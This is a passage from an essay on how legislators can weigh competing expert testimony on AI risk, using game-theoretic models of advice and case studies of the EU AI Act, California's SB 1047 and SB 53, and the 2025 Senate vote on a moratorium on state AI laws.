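Goldman thinks a novice should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does, if the two are otherwise equal. He cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, which looked at research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap could exist without any cheating if the companies mostly funded studies of drugs that already looked promising. But if a company's studies rarely reach unfavourable conclusions, a novice can learn little from a favourable one.

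A legislator has reason to discount company heads and investors in every AI coalition because they have money at stake. Biases that affect a whole field are harder for outsiders to see. Goldman warns, for example, that researchers may habitually exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. AI safety researchers get more grants if the public thinks AI is dangerous, while people who build AI do better if the public thinks it is manageable.

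Experts with no money at stake can still reason badly. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. A scientist who has spent 10 years warning about AI, or mocking those warnings, may find it hard to back down. Looking at interests therefore works better for choosing between individual witnesses than between coalitions.

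Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge now may later become one that anyone can check. Few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Correct answers to hard questions with many possible answers are the most impressive, because they are hard to reach by luck. Nobody could land a spacecraft on the Moon by guessing, but if 64 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, two of them on average will get all five right.

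People who expected AI to improve quickly have been more accurate so far, as the forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad show, but nobody can have a useful track record on predicting extinction. Mizrahi also cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not much better than chance. That seems too pessimistic for experts who get quick feedback, such as weather forecasters, but experts on superintelligence get no such feedback.

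A committee could still test its witnesses on questions that will be settled sooner. It could ask each witness for 10 dated predictions, such as whether an AI system will complete a particular research project without help by the end of next year, and invite them back to discuss the results.

### When to believe a speaker

Goldman's tests take time, but a legislator in a 45-minute meeting has to decide immediately how far to believe the person talking. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when it is sensible to believe a speaker in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). In their model, which Lupia explains in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), a listener has to choose between two options. A speaker, who may lie, tells her whether the first is better or worse than the second.

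With nothing to keep the speaker honest, he can persuade her only if she thinks that he may know something useful and that he probably shares her interests. "Probably" here means a chance above 50%. Suppose the speaker knows the truth, tells it if he shares her interests, and lies if his interests conflict with hers. If she puts the chance of shared interests at *c*, his statement has a likelihood ratio of

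*c* ÷ (1 − *c*).

At *c* = 0.5 the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing, while at *c* = 0.8 it is 4 and she learns a lot. But *c* is only her opinion of him, and if she misjudges his interests or his knowledge, he can persuade her of something false.

Lupia and McCubbins found that three outside forces can substitute for a speaker's good character: a chance that someone will check the statement, a penalty for lying, and a visible sacrifice by the speaker. In their laboratory tests, people earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Another participant advised them and might profit from their success or their failure. In some rounds, the researchers punished false advice or checked it. Lupia concludes that people who lack detailed information can still choose well in a range of such settings.

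His earlier study covered a real election in California, in which voters had to choose among five rival measures on insurance after campaigns that cost more than $80 million. Voters who knew little about the measures except who had endorsed them could vote much as well-informed voters did. This worked because they had a good idea of what the endorsers wanted, whereas a legislator may not know what the people behind an AI campaign want.

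Penalties for lying and independent testing work well for claims about what AI companies have done. California can fine a developer that lies about its safety plan, and Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model if the company agrees. No court could fine someone for a false estimate of the chance of extinction, because nobody could prove it false. To judge estimates like that, legislators can look only at personal sacrifices, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares, and these are evidence only of sincerity. A legislator would therefore do well to ask a company for its test results and the records behind them before asking how worried it is.

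### An adviser who wants a little more

Most lobbyists share some of a legislator's interests. A campaigner and an MP may both want to prevent a disaster, but the campaigner wants stricter rules than the MP would choose with the same facts. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such an adviser can credibly give.

Suppose the right strictness of AI policy is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Only the adviser knows this number. The legislator wants policy to match it, while the adviser wants policy to be higher by *b*. Both know *b*, but the legislator cannot check what the adviser tells her.

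He can't simply report the number. If she believed him, he would add *b* to it, and because she knows this, she would not believe him. He can only tell her which of a few ranges the number falls in. With two ranges, she chooses the middle of whichever one he names. If the border between them is at *a*, she chooses *a*/2 after a low report and (1 + *a*)/2 after a high one. He reports honestly only if he is indifferent between those two policies when the true number is exactly *a*. His preferred policy, *a* + *b*, must then lie halfway between them:

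*a* + *b* = (1 + 2*a*)/4, so *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

At *b* = 0.1, the border is at 0.3. The expert can tell the legislator whether the number is below or above 0.3, and she sets policy at 0.15 or 0.65 accordingly. He can't be more precise, because a third range would require *b* to be below 1/12. The border reaches zero at *b* = 0.25, and from that point on his advice gives her no information.

The model offers one explanation, which does not require dishonesty, of why campaigners talk about "serious" risks when a legislator wants a number. A campaigner's low report narrows the risk to less than a third of the scale, while a high report leaves a range of more than two thirds. For a sceptic who wants policy 0.1 lower, the border is at 0.7, so a high report is the more informative one. A legislator therefore learns most when a campaigner admits that something is harmless or an investor admits that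 something is dangerous.

### Hearing both sides

Parliamentary committees usually invite witnesses from opposing sides. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the model to two advisers and finds that two who lean in opposite directions are better than one, unless both are too extreme. It also finds that a second adviser who leans the same way as the first, but further, adds nothing.

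An earlier version, Krishna and Morgan (1999), shows how a legislator can use each adviser to check the other. Suppose a sceptic speaks first, and a campaigner who wants policy 0.1 too high speaks second. The legislator follows the sceptic unless the campaigner asks for a policy at least 0.2 higher than the sceptic recommends, in which case she follows the campaigner.

If the right policy is 0.5, on a scale where higher numbers are stricter, the campaigner would like 0.6. When the sceptic truthfully says 0.5, the campaigner can accept that or insist on 0.7. Both are equally far from 0.6, so he has no reason to object. If the sceptic says 0.45 instead, the campaigner will insist on 0.65, because it is closer to 0.6 than 0.45 is. The sceptic tells the truth because understating would get him a stricter policy.

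The method reveals the exact number whenever it is below 0.8. Above that, the campaigner would have to ask for more than 1, which is impossible, so the legislator learns only that the number is above 0.8. She still learns far more than the campaigner alone would have told her. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan show that a further round of rebuttals can reveal the exact number above 0.8 too.

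In this model, an *extremist* has a bias of at least 0.5 and prefers the strictest or laxest possible policy, whatever the facts. Two extremists reveal nothing, and an extremist who speaks last also removes the benefit of hearing two experts. A committee on AI might therefore learn more from a campaigner who would accept some development and an investor who would accept some rules than from the most extreme people on each side.

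The result depends on the generous assumptions that both advisers know the truth, that the legislator knows how biased each of them is, and that the whole dispute fits on one scale. Nobody knows the truth about superintelligence, so legislators cannot learn it from any arrangement of witnesses. But companies know what their own tests found, and opposing witnesses who have both seen the results can stop each other from misreporting them.

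### The middle, the party and the panel

According to Lupia, most legislators decide how to vote on most bills by using shortcuts. One is to take the middle position between the experts. This makes sense when experts estimate the same quantity and make independent mistakes, because some of the mistakes will cancel out. But there can be more than one middle. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 90%, the ordinary average is about 46%. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root:

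√(1/99 × 9) ≈ 0.30, or a probability of about 23%.

Lobbyists can also shift the midpoint between rival positions by exaggerating their own. Krishna and Morgan (1999) note that hawks may take more extreme positions if they know that doves are also giving advice. Suppose one group wants policy at 0.2 and another wants it at 0.6, so the midpoint is 0.4. If the second group asks for 1 instead, the midpoint moves to 0.6, the policy that group wants.

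A compromise can also be worse than what either side proposes. A pause that binds only the most careful companies in one country might cost a great deal and let less careful ones take the lead. Someone who wants a worldwide ban and someone who wants no rules could both reasonably vote against it.

A legislator can sensibly follow the party if someone in it has studied the subject and shares the legislator's aims. Lupia and McCubbins asked 1,464 people about spending on prisons, after telling some of them what either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, both talk-show hosts, thought. People's responses depended on how much they thought the host knew and how often they agreed with him. Sharing his ideology mattered only as a sign of those two things.

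The party line doesn't help members choose between experts when their leader knows no more than they do. If 200 members follow a leader who has read one memo, their votes represent one opinion, like those of Goldman's guru and his disciples. AI also divides both American parties, so a leader who shares a member's views on tax may not share their views on superintelligence. Party discipline has other merits, such as letting voters know whom to blame, but it doesn't show which experts are right about AI.

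Legislators can also hand the question to an expert panel. A panel can sort out what the evidence shows, as the International AI Safety Report did, if its members are independent and come from more than one school of thought. It fails if one side chooses the members or if the whole field shares a bias. A panel may also reach agreement by writing text vague enough for everyone to sign. Legislators would still have to decide for themselves how much growth, medicine or military power the country should give up to be safer, because a panel has no special authority on that question.

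### A small chance of catastrophe

Legislators who can't decide which experts to trust often fall back on precaution, and the case for it is strong. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and governments spend heavily on dangers that kill far fewer. If one expert puts the risk at 0% and another at 10%, a legislator who gives them equal weight should act on a risk of 5%.

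One objection to this reasoning is that clever people can exploit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants superintelligence banned, named the problem *Pascal's mugging*. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. The man doesn't believe it, but however small a chance he gives the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by unlimited stakes would therefore pay any stranger who promised enough.

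Lobbyists on either side can use the same trick. A campaigner can point to extinction, and an investor can point to a dictatorship that builds superintelligence first and rules the world forever. If the stakes are large enough, each story seems to justify its policy almost regardless of the policy's drawbacks, although the two policies contradict each other.

Campaigners can reply that the probabilities they cite aren't tiny. Evan Hubinger's estimate, for instance, is above 10%, and a risk that large deserves attention without any appeal to infinite stakes. But estimates like Hubinger's are personal judgments, and a lobbyist who knows that a legislator will act on 1% has little reason to report a lower figure.

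Precaution also fails if a legislator counts only the ways in which a measure could help. Suppose a national ban has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, and a 40% chance of raising it by one point because development moves to a less careful country. The expected reduction is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points,

a fifth of what its supporters might claim. If the two chances were equal, the ban would do nothing for safety on average, however terrible extinction would be.

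A legislator can guard against exploitation by deciding in advance how probable a disaster must be to justify action and how much is worth spending to prevent it, then applying the same standard to pandemics, nuclear war and AI. She can also start with measures that are cheap, easy to repeal and likely to produce better evidence. Compulsory testing fits that description much better than a permanent ban. Supporters of a ban would answer that this approach is also risky, because the evidence might come too late.

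## Three decisions in which politicians chose

Politicians have had to choose between rival experts on AI, and three of their decisions are well documented. In 2023 the European Union decided how to regulate the general-purpose models behind chatbots. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, and in 2025 the US Senate voted to let states keep regulating AI.

The reasons the politicians published may not be their real ones. One way to test a reason is to look at what the same politician did at another time, when the reason still applied but something else had changed. For example, a governor who says he vetoed a bill because it covered only large models should, if that was the real reason, object to the next bill that does the same.

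### Europe's dispute over foundation models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use, so a system for the police would face more scrutiny than one that recommends songs. This approach was hard to apply to *foundation models*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because people can use them for almost anything. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to regulate the developers of all foundation models, whatever the use. The law also needed approval from the Council, which represents the 27 national governments.

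By the end of October, negotiators seemed to have a two-tier compromise. Most foundation models would face light rules, while the most powerful would also have to pass tests before release and audits afterwards. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the talks stalled on 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy rejected the compromise. Parliament's negotiators left the room. Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that at that point he would have given the law at most a 10% chance.

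The three governments explained their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a *model card* describing each model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Companies that broke the codes would face no penalties at first, though governments might add some later. They argued mainly that the risks lay in how AI is used rather than the technology itself.

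Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, made the same argument with an analogy that Willison (2023) quotes. Criminals can write malware in the programming language C, but governments ban the malware, not the language. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and other scientists took the opposite view in two open letters, which Marcus quotes at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. They argued that only a model's developer knows its training data, safeguards and likely weaknesses, so a small company building a product on the model cannot repair a dangerous flaw. They estimated that the rules would cover fewer than 20 developers worldwide, each with more than $100 million. Without the rules, they argued, thousands of smaller companies would be liable for faults they could not fix.

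A minister without technical training could check part of the scientists' case by asking small companies whether they could inspect or repair the models they used. Mensch's analogy with the programming language C is weaker, because C does nothing until somebody writes a program in it, while a foundation model can have dangerous abilities that its developer never planned. He was right, though, that a law on harmful uses also covers harm done with small models.

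Endorsements from scientists could not settle the dispute, because LeCun joined more than 150 researchers and business leaders in warning against over-regulation, according to The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame*.

The interests of domestic AI companies better explain the three governments' choice. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reported that France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha both opposed rules on foundation models, and that ministers openly wanted to protect the two companies. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, appeared at an Aleph Alpha press conference and said that Europe would not have won much if it had "the best regulation but no European companies". Cédric O, a former French digital minister who part-owned and advised Mistral, warned that the law could "kill" the company.

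These companies had unusually good access to ministers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Mistral was a few months old and had 22 employees when Emmanuel Macron, the French president, invited it to dinner. Larger companies lobbied too. That year, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the main German and French industry federations had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier plan.

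France's earlier conduct also supports this explanation. In May 2022, before Mistral existed, France chaired the Council and proposed regulating foundation models regardless of how people used them. O, who was still a minister that year, told a conference in New York, "we need more regulation". Eighteen months later both France and O opposed binding rules. Mistral's founding was not the only change in that time, because ChatGPT had come out and Parliament had written a stricter text than France's. But ChatGPT's success had made many other people keener on regulation, while France became less keen.

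The final law fell between the positions:

| Proposal | Most foundation models | The most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding rules | The same binding rules |
| Two-tier compromise, October | Light rules | Tests before release, then audits |
| France, Germany and Italy, November | Model cards and codes of conduct, with no penalties at first | The same |
| Commission's new offer, 19 November | Light rules | An extra code of conduct, not binding |
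| Agreement, December | Transparency rules | Further binding duties |

Negotiators reached the agreement after 36 hours of talks. They set the threshold between the tiers at 10²⁵ training operations, the figure Sanders and Casar later used for their pause. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was then the only model above that threshold. This made the compromise easier for Paris and Berlin to accept, because the strictest duties fell on an American company. Negotiators were also under pressure to agree. Fortune (2023) warned that the European elections of June 2024 would leave little time for another attempt, and failure would have embarrassed both governments and Parliament.

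Supporters of both sides could claim some success. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable", and Corporate Europe Observatory thought that industry had won, because most of the duties Parliament wanted had gone. But the most powerful models came under binding rules, against the three governments' wishes, and ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of the exemption among the group's achievements. ControlAI had helped to publicise the dispute, partly with a poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reported that more than two thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models. However, Parliament had demanded binding rules since June, months before the campaign began, so it would probably have insisted on some anyway.

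Extinction was a minor theme. The scientists' letters warned of severe risks to the safety of millions of people, and Marcus added "runaway AI, if it's really a thing" to a list that began with misinformation and cybercrime.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and campaigned for it. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The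 attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, Nancy Pelosi and the start-up founders. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such safety rules. Li feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they had to be able to shut them down and might be held liable for what other people did with them. A legislator could check the shutdown objection against the bill, because the final version required this ability only for models under the developer's direct control, but the fear of liability was harder to dismiss.

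In July Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed new agency and the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. A developer's support for a rule that would bind it is normally a strong cue, but Anthropic's support was a weaker one because it had helped rewrite the rule.

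Legislators mostly sided with Wiener. The senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, before the heaviest lobbying, and the assembly passed the amended version in August by 48 to 16. (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41 to 9, probably an early count.) The senate then approved the amendments by 30 to 9, so opposition there had grown even though the bill had become milder. Newsom could decide the matter alone, because supporters would have needed 54 votes in the assembly to override a veto, and the legislature had not overridden one for more than 40 years.

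Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The bill's sponsors used the same number in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world. A state with most of the leading companies can do the most good by regulating them, but it also has the most to lose if they leave.

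Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before it acted. He gave three main objections:

- The bill covered only large and expensive models, although small ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a "false sense of security".
- It ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to basic tasks.
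- It did not rest on enough empirical study of what AI systems could do.

In a post quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, because a law that applies only to large models can burden one that writes recipes and miss a small one that designs toxins.

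But Newsom's first two objections look weaker because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies regardless of where anyone uses the models. If either feature had been enough to make him veto SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The more important difference was in what the bills required. SB 53 made developers publish their safety plans and report incidents, but it left out the shutdown duty and the kind of liability for catastrophes in SB 1047, which were among the features companies had fought hardest.

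Concern for the industry therefore fits the veto better than the objections about size and use. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, had warned that the bill would stifle innovation and endanger California's position. Party doesn't explain the decision, because Democrats wrote the bill, passed it, campaigned against it and vetoed it. Newsom wasn't against regulating AI in general either. According to California Compute, he signed 17 other AI bills that September.

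Expert cues may have mattered too. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li would help the state develop "workable guardrails". The public record does not show whether he trusted her judgement or wanted a respected scientist's name beside a decision he had already made.

### From the veto to SB 53

Li co-led the governor's working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. They recommended that developers disclose more about safety, outsiders test models, companies report serious incidents, and the law protect whistleblowers. They did not take a side on SB 1047. They reported that evidence for some severe risks had grown since the veto, and considered computing power a useful but imperfect way to decide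 which models a law should cover.

Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. In July he added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, crediting the working group's recommendations. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, this time without its earlier doubts about whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

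The group did part of a policy broker's job. It gave Newsom an expert reason to sign a safety law, and it gave Wiener proposals that Newsom could hardly call unscientific. Its report also addressed the lack of empirical study that Newsom had raised in his third objection, which offers a more favourable explanation of why he accepted a size threshold he had criticised. But Newsom had chosen the group's leaders, who included a prominent opponent of SB 1047 and nobody from the groups that sponsored the bill. The group also didn't bargain with either side. Wiener did the bargaining himself, by giving up most of what the companies had opposed.

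### The Senate's vote on state laws

In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which might have prevented SB 53 from ever taking effect. The House had approved the moratorium in May as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

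The Senate's version put financial pressure on states. It linked the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate.

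The moratorium's opponents were a much broader group than the supporters of SB 1047. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Members of the Consumer Federation of America telephoned their senators. AI safety groups also campaigned against the moratorium, and Amodei argued in a newspaper article that ten years was far too long when AI might transform the world within two.

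Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was the most important person in the dispute. She wanted states to be able to protect children online and to protect musicians from copies of their voices, as a 2024 Tennessee law did. Cruz offered her a deal that would cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on those subjects. She agreed, then changed her mind within about a day. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that opponents had argued even the weaker version would leave consumers unprotected. On 30 June she joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium. It passed 99 to 1 early the next morning.

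The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats and their allies wanted to remove it, they needed only four Republicans:

47 + 4 = 51.

Blackburn and Collins had sponsored the amendment, and Josh Hawley also opposed the moratorium, so the amendment needed only one more Republican to pass. Once the compromise failed, other senators had little to gain by defending the moratorium, which was unpopular and likely to lose. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

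Extinction risk played a small part in the reasons politicians gave for opposing the moratorium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes Blackburn on her work with state legislators and parents. Greene came closest to the safety groups' argument when she said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, but she also objected that the moratorium took power from the states.

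The amendment would probably have passed without any group that worried about extinction, since concerns about children, artists and states' rights were enough to win over the few Republicans it needed. The safety groups still benefited, because they could keep pursuing state regulation of catastrophic risks, largely thanks to people who wanted to regulate other things. New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature, and the new version of SB 53 appeared eight days later.

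Blackburn's later conduct supports the reasons she gave. In March 2026 she released a draft AI law that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The draft included bills on children's safety online and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. She was willing to limit the states if federal law provided the protections she wanted. She may have had another motive. Five weeks after the vote she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee, and the moratorium would have reduced a governor's power.

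### Preemption after the vote

Cruz said in September 2025 that his idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money.

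An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law expensive to defend. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, though Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

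The White House also learned from the Senate vote. The national law it requested in March 2026 would let states decide where data centres go and keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. In AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), Neil Chilson, a Republican policy expert, said the plan read like "an attempt to build a larger tent". Blackburn welcomed it as a roadmap. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the text quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The administration had made concessions on most of the subjects that defeated the moratorium, but kept the ban on state rules for how companies build AI, the rules that matter most to people worried about extinction.

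Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a different bargain in June. In exchange for the three-year freeze on state rules for AI development, their draft would have imposed federal rules on the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that independent auditors would have checked these companies every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. A company that failed to comply would have owed up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

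Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety advocate could reasonably have supported it, because federal audits would have gone further than California's transparency law, but Congress might have weakened the audits and kept the preemption. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia was willing to let Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he disliked the freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

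The formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower and would stop states from adding duties in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. After the November elections, Trahan proposed *floor preemption*, in which a federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stay in force. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could still require a report within 72 hours. Lau and colleagues note that her new version also requires disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

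A floor would please the states but give companies little of what they want, since companies could still face up to 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel as Fiefia that the industry's real aim was a consistent national approach. Delay makes that harder, because each new state law creates another group of officials who want to keep it. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that overrides state AI laws in general. Even in the new Congress, a bill that lets states go further would have to survive Trump's veto.

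### Comparing the decisions

| | AI Act, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | Moratorium, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lobbies | Mistral, Aleph Alpha and larger companies against scientists and campaigners | Most large AI companies, start-ups and investors against safety groups | Large technology companies against state officials, consumer, child-safety and artists' groups |
| Who could block | A few large governments | One governor | A few Republican senators |
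| Stated reason | Regulate uses; protect innovation | The bill covers the wrong models and lacks evidence | States must be able to protect citizens |
| Experts | Divided | Divided | Less important |
| Best explanation | National industry | State industry, perhaps with expert cues | Constituents and states' own powers |
| Weight of extinction risk | Small | Large for the sponsors, unclear for Newsom | Small |

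Party affiliation explains little in any of the three decisions. French centrists, German social democrats and greens, and the Italian right jointly opposed the same rules, and Republican governors helped defeat a measure that a Republican White House wanted. Constituency and industry are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because companies employ voters and pay taxes.

In each case, a few people who could block an agreement mattered more than the size of the majority. SB 1047 had 48 supporters in the assembly, but the governor vetoed it. A campaign that counts supporters can easily overlook someone who can block a law.

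The record has large gaps. Nobody has published what Macron heard at dinner, what Newsom's donors told him or who telephoned Blackburn on the day she abandoned the compromise. Politicians also choose reasons they can defend in public, so a governor is more likely to write about flawed thresholds than about companies that threaten to leave. Comparing politicians' conduct over time helps identify their actual reasons, but a shift in position may be an honest change of mind.

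In November 2023 Viscount Camrose, then Britain's minister for AI, said the government would not regulate AI in the short term because new rules could harm innovation. After leaving office, he signed ControlAI's statement, which asks for binding regulation. He may have learned more about the danger, or leaving office may have freed him to state a view he already held.
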